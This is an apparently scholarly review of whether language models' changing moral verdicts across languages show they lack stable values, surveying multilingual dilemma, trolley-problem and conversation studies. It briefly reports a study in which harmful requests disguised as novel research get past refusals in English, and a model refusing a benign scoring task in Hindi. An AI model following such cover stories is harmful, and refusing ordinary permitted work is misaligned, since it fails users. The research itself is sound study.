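# Cross-lingual inconsistency as evidence against language models holding stable values

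## The argument from translated moral verdicts

Large language models sometimes answer the same moral question differently in different languages. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this shows. Some conclude that the models hold no values and only reproduce patterns in their training text. Others think it shows much less, perhaps only that researchers are asking the questions poorly.

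*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) opens with a family dispute. A young man's wealthy parents refuse to support his pregnant girlfriend financially unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been dating for six months. A language model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given the story in English but supported the parents when given a standard Chinese translation.

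Li and colleagues also had the model read the story in one language and write out its reasoning in the other. The verdict followed the language of the reasoning. The model appealed to equality and the parents' unfair power over the woman when it reasoned in English, and to loyalty and the protection of the family line when it reasoned in Chinese. One story is not enough to establish how common such reversals are. Across the nine models tested on every combination of the two languages, however, between about 16 and 37 percent of verdicts changed when both story and reasoning switched from English to Chinese. These figures use, for each model, the set of stories on which more of its verdicts changed.

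### How a language model comes to give a verdict

Developers first train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The writing covers many languages, but most leading models learn mainly from English, as Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Model, Many Morals*. Nobody writes a moral code into the model at this stage. The writing includes sermons, advice columns, court rulings and family quarrels, and whatever the model can later do with a moral question grows out of predicting them.

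Developers then tune the model. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) names two stages of tuning. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Companies also use tuning to give the assistant a character. Anthropic taught its model Claude to associate itself with sentences such as "I have a deep commitment to being good", according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. A tuned model therefore produces first-person statements about its principles, and the dispute is about whether the model actually holds any.

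A verdict is the model's answer to one moral question, in a form that researchers can count. Li and colleagues took many of their stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. The model had to return a single letter, Y if the narrator acted wrongly and N if not, with a short explanation. The letter doesn't show how strongly the model favored that answer. Li and colleagues set the models to always give the most probable output, so a model that puts 51 percent on "wrong" returns the same letter as one that puts 99 percent on it. A very small change inside the model can flip the 51 percent verdict without flipping the 99 percent one.

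A value is a standing disposition to count a kind of consideration, such as harm to a child or a broken promise, for or against actions across many cases. A single verdict cannot show that a model has one, so researchers have to infer it from how well the model's answers fit together. One obvious way to check is to compare its answers to the same question in two languages.

### The steps

The translation argument, which moves from changed verdicts to absent values, draws its parts from several authors. In order, they run like this:

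1. The same moral question gets different verdicts from the same model in different languages.
2. Chance, mistranslation and failure to understand the question do not account for the difference.
3. Whoever holds a value applies it alike to the same case in any language.
4. So the model does not hold the values that its verdicts seem to express.
5. The best explanation is surface pattern matching: the model produces each answer from word associations in the text of that language, without applying a moral consideration that carries over to new wordings.

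The argument is deductive up to step (4). Step (3) requires the verdict on a case to match the verdict on its translation wherever the value settles the case. Step (1) is that the verdicts sometimes differ, and step (2) is that these differences are not accidental. Anyone who credits the model with the value must therefore reject one of these three steps or deny that the value settles the cases where the verdicts differ.

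That last objection applies more widely than it first appears. A person who cares about both family loyalty and fair treatment may feel torn over the paternity test, and a slight nudge could change their verdict even though they still care about both. If the paternity story is the only evidence, step (4) can establish at most that the model has no fixed ranking of loyalty and fairness.

Step (5) is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on which rival explanations it considers. A critic can accept that the model lacks the values its verdicts suggest and still think that it applies real moral considerations, with different weights in different languages. Farid and colleagues traced models' moral reasoning back to training text and found word-for-word overlap of only about 3 percent. This rules out the crudest version of step (5), in which models copy their moral reasoning,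 but not versions in which they match patterns without copying.

### Who holds which part

Hardly anyone disputes that models' moral verdicts sometimes change when a question is translated. Li and colleagues found such changes between English and Chinese, and Farid and colleagues found them for 13 models in six languages. There is less agreement about how often verdicts change and on what sorts of questions.

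Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) state the consistency premise, step (3), most plainly. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, they assume, without arguing for it, that consistency is "a necessary condition to have a value". For translation, they add that a person fluent in several languages will answer versions of the same question similarly, and they expect some noise because translations are imperfect. "Similarly" is a weaker requirement than "alike" because it allows a few flipped verdicts, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

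Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set a stricter requirement. They ask for a coherent policy, meaning that verdicts stay the same as long as the morally relevant features of a situation do, and respond when those features change. The second condition is needed because a program that answered "wrong" to every question would pass any translation test, yet no one would credit it with values. They test actions rather than opinions. In one scenario, an agent that monitors an industrial site must decide whether to enter a code that stops a chemical leak, against its instructions to wait for a legal review. They paraphrased the scenarios rather than translating them, and rewording alone, with every relevant fact held fixed, changed the rate at which a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points. They suggest that agents built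 on language models are not currently "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply", where alignment means making AI systems follow human values or intentions.

The best-known public statement of the conclusion comes from Stephen Casper, a graduate student at MIT when he told TechCrunch in 2025 that models do not really have a "stable, coherent set of beliefs and preferences" and are "imitators deep down". MIT News ran the remark with a stronger summary, that AI does not develop "value systems" at all. Casper shares the translation argument's conclusion, but the study he was discussing does not rest on translation. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) varied the order of answer options, the answer format and the prompts.

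Some people think language models reach moral verdicts by surface pattern matching, or at least that nobody has ruled this out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. They present this as a gap in current testing. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, likewise describes their paper in *Nature* as an explanation of why existing methods fall short of proving moral competence, which is different from showing that models only imitate it.

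*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also supports the view that models reproduce surface patterns, but its evidence is too much consistency. The 13 models in the study justified their choices in the same elevated moral language whatever the dilemma, and in some of them the justification did not match the chosen action. This finding is compatible with the translation argument, even though one treats uniformity as a sign of imitation and the other treats variation as one. The first concerns whether the style of justification responds to the case, and the second concerns whether the verdict on a single case stays the same in another language. A model could easily fail both tests. Together, the findings show that inconsistency is not the only reason people call a model an imitator, and that a perfectly consistent model would not end the argument.

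Some researchers think others are too pessimistic about models' moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that when leading models write a scheme for marking analyses of a moral case, they include 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written schemes. This is evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, but it doesn't show whether they weigh those considerations consistently.

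### Why translate instead of rephrasing

To find out whether a model responds to the meaning of a story or to its words, a researcher has to change the words and keep the meaning. Paraphrasing within one language does this only partly. A paraphrase of the paternity story will probably still contain "pregnant" and "parents", and its synonyms appear in much the same sort of English text as the words they replace. A Chinese translation shares none of those words or even their script, and the model learned its Chinese largely from text written by different people about different families. If the model gives the same verdict in both languages, associations between English words cannot fully explain it.

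In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) base a test of understanding on the example of a colleague fluent in French and English, who should give the same answer in either language when asked whether a statement is true. Their longer paper, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), connects the test to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression picks out (its reference) from how it presents that thing (its sense). Someone who doesn't know that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus may believe different things about the two, but should not once they learn it.

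Ohmer and colleagues had the model translate the test material itself. If a model translates an English sentence into German and then answers the two versions differently, it is inconsistent by its own standard, and an outside translator's errors can't explain the difference. In the 2023 test, a version of ChatGPT judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. Its answers to the translated versions matched its answers to the English originals in 84 percent of cases for German and 76 percent for Chinese.

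The model is several generations old. The sentence pairs also have no moral content, which is a problem for step (2). If a model changes its answer to one in six plain comprehension questions when the language changes, it has a general difficulty with language, and its moral flips may be another symptom of that. To count against values in particular, moral verdicts would have to flip more often than answers to such questions, or flip in a way that tracks the moral features of the cases. Otherwise the same reasoning would show that the model doesn't grasp sentence meaning either. Ohmer and colleagues concluded roughly that about their model, which makes the moral argument look like a special case of a broader objection.

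Translation also has a weakness that rewording mostly lacks, because the language of a question is a clue about who is asking. In another of Li and colleagues' stories, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their apartment, to stop showering together. In English, the model judged her to be in the wrong for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it cleared her, explaining that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the English story places the family in China, but the instructions had told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker. If the model also treated the family as Chinese, it was judging a slightly different case, and step (3) applies only when the case is the same.

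Agreement across languages is therefore easier to interpret than disagreement. It is good evidence that something other than wording drives the verdict, and better evidence than agreement across paraphrases could be.

### Three conclusions of different strength

"Models don't have values" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would support one of them may do nothing for another.

The claim that a model lacks stable values can mean that it has no values at all, so that nothing in it consistently counts harm or fairness for or against an action. "Imitators deep down" suggests this reading, and the MIT News summary more or less states it. Translated verdicts alone can't establish it. Step (4) rules out only the particular values that the changed verdicts seemed to express. To show that the model has none, someone would have to show that no moral consideration survives translation,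 including the ones nobody disputes. A model that wavered over paternity tests but condemned torture for fun in every language would be a counterexample.

A weaker claim is that a model has no stable values. It weighs moral considerations, but the weights, or the harshness of its judgments, depend on the language or something else in the prompt. Casper's phrase "stable, coherent set" fits this claim better than the stronger one. Li and colleagues hold a similar view, since they think the models they studied mostly keep their priorities but change their severity, meaning how much it takes before they condemn. However, a model can be stable within each language and still differ between languages. If a model supported the parents in Chinese through any number of rewordings, and condemned them in English just as reliably, it would fail step (3). Yet someone who used it only in Chinese would find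 it entirely predictable, and might reasonably say that it had values, though different ones from those its English users see.

The claim may instead be only that the model has no values that these tests can reveal. Khan and colleagues make this narrower claim, arguing that survey-style questioning is so sensitive to presentation that its results are weak evidence about the underlying model. Unreliable results don't show that the model lacks values. The same doubt applies to studies that find admirable values by asking multiple-choice questions.

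Moore's own position doesn't fully match any of the three. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from his university's AI institute, he says that models are very inconsistent on controversial topics, "so we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them". The restriction to controversial topics matters because he and his colleagues found large models fairly consistent overall, and more so on less divisive topics. He therefore denies that models hold a view on euthanasia, for example, but not that they support women's rights. He also doubts that people should want perfect consistency from a model on contested questions, and would rather see it give a range of positions than repeat one. If developers took that advice, a model could fail step (3) on euthanasia by design.

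## What happens when moral questions are translated

Step (1) of the translation argument is the behavioral claim that a model will sometimes give different verdicts on the same moral question when asked in two languages. Some of the first systematic tests appeared in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. These tests are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the result depends on what a researcher decides to count.

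### Dilemmas with a stated principle

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, gave four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 in seven languages: English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. In one dilemma, Rajesh wants to rent a house in a vegetarian neighborhood and has to decide whether to hide that he eats meat. In another, Monica has to decide whether to give her friend Aisha first authorship of a paper on which Monica did most of the work. The team translated everything with Google's software, then translated it back into English to check the meaning.

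They first asked for a verdict without giving any guidance. The options were that the person should do it, that they shouldn't, or that the model couldn't decide. The team listed these in all six possible orders and ran each order five times. GPT-4's English verdict on Rajesh was the opposite of its verdict in most of the other languages. ChatGPT's English and Hindi verdicts conflicted on all four dilemmas.

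Some of these verdicts varied even within one language. GPT-4 gave the same answer about Rajesh every time in English, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, but in Swahili it gave its most common answer only 56.6 percent of the time, so listing the options in a different order was probably enough to change it. Its answers in Hindi and Russian varied nearly as much. But if GPT-4 reversed its English verdict in most of the six other languages, this variation can't explain every reversal, because at least one must have been in Spanish, Arabic or Chinese, where its answer never changed.

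Rajesh's problem also shows what gets lost when researchers translate a story word for word. A vegetarian neighborhood is a familiar idea in much of India but an odd one in Russia. *MET* (2026) criticizes multilingual moral tests for translating such culture-specific details directly instead of adapting them. Adapted stories might be a fairer test of whether a model understands local norms, but they would be useless for step (1) because the model would no longer be judging the same case.

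In the second part of the experiment, the prompt stated an ethical policy, such as putting loyalty above impartiality, and told the model to decide strictly by that policy. Each dilemma came with nine policies and their nine opposites, and reordering the options brought the total to 432 prompts per language. Because each policy implies a verdict, Agarwal and colleagues could score the models for accuracy. GPT-4 got 93.3 percent right in English, 88.4 percent in Spanish and 62.7 percent in Hindi. A model that gave the same verdict whatever the policy would get about 50 percent, because every policy comes with its opposite. ChatGPT never did much better than that, even in English, where it got 58.8 percent.

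The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two languages. Agarwal and colleagues don't report it, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum. GPT-4 answered 93.3 percent of the prompts correctly in English and 62.7 percent in Hindi, so it must have given different answers to at least 30.6 percent of them. The minimum for Spanish is only 4.9 percent.

A 30 percent flip rate in Hindi is high, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4's values. The policy already specified which consideration should take priority, and the model still gave the wrong answer. A person who read Hindi badly would make the same mistake regardless of their values.

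It's also possible that the model understood the policy but stuck to its own preference. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often each model kept its unguided verdict when the policy required a different one (bias) and how often it abandoned that verdict when the policy supported it (confusion). GPT-4 scored lowest on both. All three models had similar bias scores in English and Spanish, and again in Hindi and Chinese. The researchers take this as a hint that weak language skills may not fully explain the results, but they leave open whether the differences reflect culture or poor performance.

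### Reasoning scores and verdicts

In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, the same four researchers (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) then gave the same three models a longer test, the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that the psychologist James Rest designed to measure moral development. A respondent reads a dilemma, gives a verdict, and then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. The top choice earns 40 points, and the next three earn 30, 20 and 10. The P-score is the total given to considerations of principle, such as justice or individual rights, rather than self-interest or social convention.

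The team used nine dilemmas, including all four from the policy experiment. They prepared 48 versions of each prompt by shuffling the verdicts and the considerations. They dropped Arabic because two of the models' answers ran past the length limit.

GPT-4 was the strongest model in both studies. Its results by language were:

| Language | Accuracy under a stated policy, % (Agarwal and colleagues) | P-score (Khandelwal and colleagues) |
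|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 88.4 | 54.1 |
| Russian | 87.2 | 53.3 |
| Arabic | 79.4 | not tested |
| Swahili | 71.5 | 47.4 |
| Chinese | 69.9 | 49.4 |
| Hindi | 62.7 | 42.4 |

The two measures rank the languages almost identically, which suggests that GPT-4 was worse at moral problems of any kind in some languages. The studies aren't independent, though, since they share their authors, models, translation software and nearly half of their dilemmas. In later work, models also seem to do worse in Hindi. Farid and colleagues found that models' written moral reasoning was shorter in Hindi than in English or Chinese and used less moral vocabulary.

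If verdicts changed only because a model was bad at a language, they should change most in Hindi and least in Spanish and Russian. All three models did give similar verdicts in Spanish and English. But for GPT-4 and Llama 2, the Russian verdicts differed most from the English ones, even though GPT-4's P-score was only about two points lower in Russian than in English. ChatGPT's verdicts were fairly similar in English and Russian.

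The Rajesh dilemma shows the same thing on a small scale. GPT-4 reversed its verdict on Rajesh in most languages in the policy study, but its P-scores for that dilemma in the other study did not differ significantly between languages. It apparently chose equally principled considerations but reached different conclusions, although the two studies used different prompts. Its choice of considerations varied a great deal when the question was whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, with P-scores of 64 in English, 60 in Spanish, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi.

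Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the models picked up the values of each language's speakers from their training text. On a map of national cultures drawn from the World Values Survey, Russia is further from the English-speaking countries than Spain or China is. But Russia and China are close together on that map, and every model's verdicts in Russian differed significantly from its verdicts in Chinese. The researchers suggest that a diagonal line across the map, with Russia on one side and Spain and China on the other, might matter more than distance. That could be right, but with so few languages it is easy to find a line that fits the results.

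The study doesn't report a flip rate either. It presents verdicts as a grid of colors, which shows that they change between languages but not how often. In every language, all the models said that an employer should hire a minority candidate despite the community's prejudice, and that a rich country should share its innovations with a poor neighbor. But each model's verdict on whether students should occupy a university building to protest against the Vietnam War varied by language.

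### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Nine dilemmas are too few to support a general claim. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used far more cases, though much simpler ones. The cases came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgments on a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and the participant chooses which. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 of these cases in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each one twice, with the order of the groups reversed. They gave the resulting 98,440 prompts to 19 models, including versions of GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

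The cases vary along six dimensions: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, women or men, young or old, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. On each dimension, the researchers recorded how often the model saved the first kind. In one example, the car will hit either a boy or an elderly man. In German and Swahili, the model saved the boy because of the life ahead of him, but in Chinese it saved the old man because of his experience and his greater contribution to society.

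Jin and colleagues measured how much each model's preferences varied by calculating a standard deviation across all 107 languages. It ranged from 14.7 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper describes them as the spread of the models' distance from human answers, but its formula uses the six preferences themselves. If the formula is right and the units are percentage points, each number combines the variation in all six preferences. Dividing by the square root of six, as Jin and colleagues do with another of their scores, gives roughly 6 to 10 points per preference. With a spread of 10 points, a model that saved the young in 70 percent of cases on average might typically do so in 60 to 80 percent of them, depending on the language.

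Bigger and newer models were not clearly more consistent. The largest Llama 2 scored 18.5, the largest Llama 3 scored 15.3, and the largest Llama 3.1 scored 18.0. GPT-3 and GPT-4 scored nearly the same, at 15.1 and 15.8. The largest Gemma 2 model scored 21.7 and the smallest 22.9.

The variation was larger on some of the six dimensions than on others. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the preferences Llama 3.1 70B showed in each, they got four clusters. In three of them, the model always saved humans over animals. In the fourth, which includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, it gave animals more weight. In a cluster that includes Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur, it had almost no preference for fit people over unfit ones. English was in the same cluster as Finnish and Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply adopts the moral views of a language's speakers.

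Jin and colleagues also tested whether models did worse in low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. They used a different measure, misalignment, which is the distance between a model's six preferences and those of human participants. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 2.45. For most models, misalignment did not correlate significantly with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.51 in Hindi, compared with 0.58 in Icelandic and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

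This may be consistent with the two earlier studies, even though Hindi and Swahili did badly in them. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hindi is one of the five most widely spoken languages in the trolley study, but Agarwal and colleagues class it as low-resource. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since following a stated policy through a story about scientific authorship takes more skill in a language than choosing between a boy and an old man. And human participants are an odd standard for this purpose, because a model that chose at random would match them fairly well on any dimension where people are divided. GPT-4o Mini had the worst misalignment score of the 19 models because it was too decisive. For instance, it always saved humans over animals, while people only usually do.

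Many of the models would otherwise have declined to answer, so Jin and colleagues ended each prompt with the beginning of an answer, "it should save", and let the model complete it. The study therefore measured forced choices, which some models might never volunteer in conversation.

### Newer models

Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025), in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, tested a later generation of models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3. They wrote 500 questions in five categories and translated them from English into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. One category, moral judgment, included questions such as whether you should always tell the truth. The models answered yes, no or maybe and gave a short justification, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded from 1 to 5 against a rubric.

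On moral judgment, average grades ran from 4.49 for Llama to 4.99 for GPT-5 and Claude. These grades don't measure consistency across languages, because the rubric is based on how well an answer is justified, and a model could say yes in Spanish and no in Arabic and earn full marks for both. The choice of grader also made about as much difference as the gap between the best and worst models. When GPT-5 and Qwen regraded a sample, GPT-5's grades were about 0.6 points higher than Gemini's, and Qwen's were about 0.5 lower.

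Their most useful result for step (1) comes from the questions about law. When asked in Chinese whether something was legal, Qwen tended to assume the user was in China and to answer from Chinese law alone. Qwen took the language as a clue about who was asking, which involves no moral disagreement. The model in the story about shared showers may have done the same.

Basu and colleagues also disguised some harmful requests, for example by presenting them as research for a novel. On these, models did better in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. They suggest that in Hindi or Swahili a model reacts to the alarming words and refuses, while in English it follows the cover story and complies. If they are right, a model can look more principled in a language because it understands that language less well.

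An informal experiment posted on an online forum in March 2026 tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored a list of topics in four languages, from 0 to 100, for how important and positive they are for society, and the scores were averaged over 20 answers for each topic. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The average standard deviation between languages was 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.4, and 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. The larger models may be more sensitive to language, but the difference was not statistically significant.

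Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. Neither pattern looks much like a value. The author acknowledges that the exercise covered few topics and languages, relied on imperfect translations, and used a single number in place of a judgment. The author does not claim to have found a separate set of values for each language.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., September 2026) is a more careful test, although its models date from 2025. It uses 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, one closer to religious values or obedience and the other to secular values or personal freedom. It tests twenty models in English and retests eleven of them in Russian, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several models from Russian companies.

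The models ranked in roughly the same order in both languages, so those that leaned most toward freedom in English also tended to do so in Russian. This is some evidence that the differences between models are stable, but weak evidence that any one model is, because the order would stay the same even if every model changed many of its verdicts in the same direction. Members of the same group had earlier tested six models in five languages and found that a single model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers varied within one language. That study used different questions and a different theory of culture, and Didenko and colleagues leave open whether the large effect of language was specific to those questions.

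In English, models chose the secular or freer option 57 percent of the time when acting on someone's behalf and 80 percent of the time when judging another person's behavior. The scenarios for the two roles were not identical, but the gap of more than 22 points, which involved no translation, is larger than the typical language differences in the trolley study or the forum experiment. If language effects show that models lack values, this gap is probably at least as strong evidence.

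### Values in real conversations

The largest recent study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), uses people's conversations with Claude rather than test questions. In each conversation, the person had asked for something subjective, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The Decoder reports that the study analyzed 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Claude is warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in English*, these covered the 20 most common languages on the platform and three models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

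Sonnet 4.6 read the conversations and marked which of 339 values Claude had expressed in each. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and reduced the list to four scales. The biggest difference between languages was on a scale from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Arabic and Hindi and most rigorous in English and Russian. The second biggest difference was on a scale from candor to execution. Claude's position on the other two scales, deference versus caution and depth versus brevity, stayed mostly the same across languages.

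This isn't really evidence for step (1), because nobody asked Claude the same question in different languages. People who write to it in Hindi may want different things from people who write in Russian, and although the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and users' expressed values, such adjustments are never complete. Warmth is also more a manner than a moral position. Anthropic's own example, which NDTV's *Hindi Claude's Personality Is Different From Others* repeats, is of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They might come away with different impressions of how good the plan is because Claude framed its assessment differently. That could matter a lot to them, but it doesn't mean that Claude reached opposite conclusions. The scale most relevant to moral verdicts is probably deference versus caution, which measures whether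 Claude goes along with a request or guards against harm, and it hardly changed across languages.

The four scales account for only about 15 percent of the variation remaining after the adjustments. The researchers checked whether Sonnet 4.6 labeled some languages differently from others, but according to The Decoder they couldn't fully rule this out. They also don't know what causes the differences. They suggest that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, which might be a good thing.

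Anthropic writes about the values that Claude expresses, which is a weaker sense of "values" than the one the translation argument uses. Huang (2025), the paper behind the company's earlier analysis of Claude's conversations, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, judging by observable patterns "rather than claims about intrinsic model properties". By that definition, a model that merely imitates a kind person has the value of kindness while the imitation lasts. The study therefore can't settle whether Claude has values in the sense of standing dispositions, so it doesn't support either side of the argument.

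### How often, and by how much

Step (1) is true. GPT-4 reversed its answer about Rajesh, and every model's preferences in the trolley study varied with language. But the evidence doesn't support a claim much more precise than "sometimes". The best direct figures are still the 16 to 37 percent that Li and colleagues found between English and Chinese. Their study covered only one pair of languages and took many of its stories from a single forum, so there is no reason to expect the same rate for questions in general.

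The studies can't be combined into one better estimate of the flip rate, because most of them don't measure flips. Suppose a model approves of six actions out of ten in both English and Chinese. Its average is the same in both languages, but if they aren't the same six actions, as many as eight of its ten verdicts may have changed. If it approved of six actions in English and only four in Chinese, at least two verdicts must have changed. Differences in yes-or-no averages, like those in the trolley study, are therefore minimum flip rates.

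Scores from 0 to 100 don't even give a minimum for how many verdicts flipped. A model that lowers its score for abortion from 62 to 56 may have moved from approval to disapproval, or it may have no threshold between those scores. Agreement with human answers is an even worse measure of consistency. If people save the young half the time, a model that does so 70 percent of the time in one language and 30 percent in another is equally misaligned with them on that dimension in both languages, although at least 40 percent of its verdicts have flipped.

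In the studies that measured their size, the typical differences between languages were moderate, at perhaps 6 to 10 points per dimension in the trolley study and 4 to 7 points in the forum experiment. These are averages over many cases, so they could reflect a complete reversal on a few questions and no change on most. The early dilemmas followed this pattern, with answers that agreed in every language about the prejudiced community but differed about the student protest.

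The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.7, and they include none released since the middle of 2026. None of the studies tested recent models on the original dilemmas, so they can't show whether translation changes verdicts less often now than it did when GPT-4 was current.

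## Separating a language effect from chance, wording and mistranslation

Step (2) of the translation argument rules out accidental differences between answers. When a model condemns the parents in English and supports them in Chinese, the language may be responsible, but there are other possible explanations. The model may choose its answers partly at random, or react to the order and labels of the options. The translation may have changed the story, or the model may read Chinese badly. A study can rule out one of these explanations without ruling out the others.

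### Chance

A language model answers by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and software then picks one. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always picks the most probable word. At 1, it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a model that puts 90 percent on "wrong" and 10 percent on "permissible" will answer "permissible" about one time in ten.

Suppose those probabilities are the same in English and Chinese, and a researcher asks the question once in each language. The chance of "wrong" in English and "permissible" in Chinese is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. The reverse combination adds another 9 percent, so the flip rate is 18 percent even though the language makes no difference. If the model gives its more likely answer only 70 percent of the time, the flip rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent.

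Some real flip rates are in this range. Farid and colleagues found that, on dilemmas from English sources, models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones 18 percent of the time, from their Russian ones 20 percent and from their Chinese ones 21 percent. A model that gave the same answer to each dilemma 90 percent of the time in every language would produce the Spanish figure by chance, so the raw rate can't rule out that explanation.

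To separate a language effect from chance, one can ask the question many times in each language and count how often the answers differ within a language. If the model answers "wrong" with probability p in English and q in Chinese, two answers in different languages differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers in the same language differ with probability 2p(1 − p) in English and 2q(1 − q) in Chinese. Subtracting the average of these two within-language rates from the between-language rate leaves (p − q)², which is zero exactly when the language doesn't change the probability of answering "wrong".

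If p is 90 percent and q is 70 percent, the raw flip rate is 34 percent and the average disagreement within a language is 30 percent. Subtracting leaves only 4 points, although the model is 20 points less likely to say "wrong" in Chinese. The correction squares the gap, which makes modest language effects look very small, so reporting the gap itself is often clearer. Both measures require many answers. With 20 answers in each language, random error in the gap is typically about 12 points, so a 20-point difference could easily be luck. With 100, the error is between 5 and 6 points.

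Li and colleagues always took the most probable output, so random sampling can't explain the flips they found. At a temperature of 0, the nearest equivalent of asking again is to make a trivial change to the question, in the same language, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Measuring how much the language matters

Mutual information measures how much knowing the language of a question helps predict a model's response. It works with any number of languages and possible answers, whereas subtraction gets awkward with eight languages and five answers.

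The calculation starts from entropy, written H(R), which measures the uncertainty in the response R. It is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. H(R|L) is the average uncertainty that remains when you know the language L. Mutual information is the difference:

I(L;R) = H(R) − H(R|L)

A model might always agree with a statement in English and always disagree in Chinese. If half of the questions are in each language, its answers split evenly, so H(R) is 1 bit. The language determines the answer, so H(R|L) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a model instead answers at random in both languages, its answers also split evenly and H(R) is again 1 bit. But knowing the language doesn't help predict the answer, so H(R|L) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.

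Both measures can be applied to a range of invented models:

| Probability of "wrong" in English, % | Probability of "wrong" in Chinese, % | Flip rate between languages, % | Average disagreement within a language, % | Difference, points | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 70 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 0.05 |
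| 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 | 64 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Mutual information can be overestimated in small samples. If a researcher asks the random model one question in each language, the two answers will differ half the time, and the formula will then return a full bit. The same problem inflates the figure for anything with many possible values, so *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) uses a normalized version to compare eight languages with 120 option orders. The measure also doesn't show why the language matters, since a mistranslated question could produce a full bit as easily as a change of values could.

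### Option order and labels

Repeating a question won't reveal a bias that affects every attempt in the same way. A model may tend to choose whichever option comes first, or whichever is labeled B. If it favors the first option in English and the second in Chinese, and the researcher always lists "wrong" first, its verdicts in the two languages will differ on every attempt, even if it has no view of the case.

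These leanings vary by language. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind the paternity-test study) gave models factual exam questions with four options, moved the correct answer from A to D, and measured the gap between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. For Qwen3-32B, it was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. The bias nearly disappeared when an earlier DeepSeek model reasoned at length before answering. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), which covers English, German, Russian, Hindi and Vietnamese, likewise attributes position bias mainly to the model, with some variation by language.

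The standard control for the order of options is counterbalancing, which means using each order equally often and averaging the results. Jin and colleagues did this in the trolley study by presenting every case in both orders. A model that always picks the first option will then choose each side half the time, which correctly suggests that it has no preference between them.

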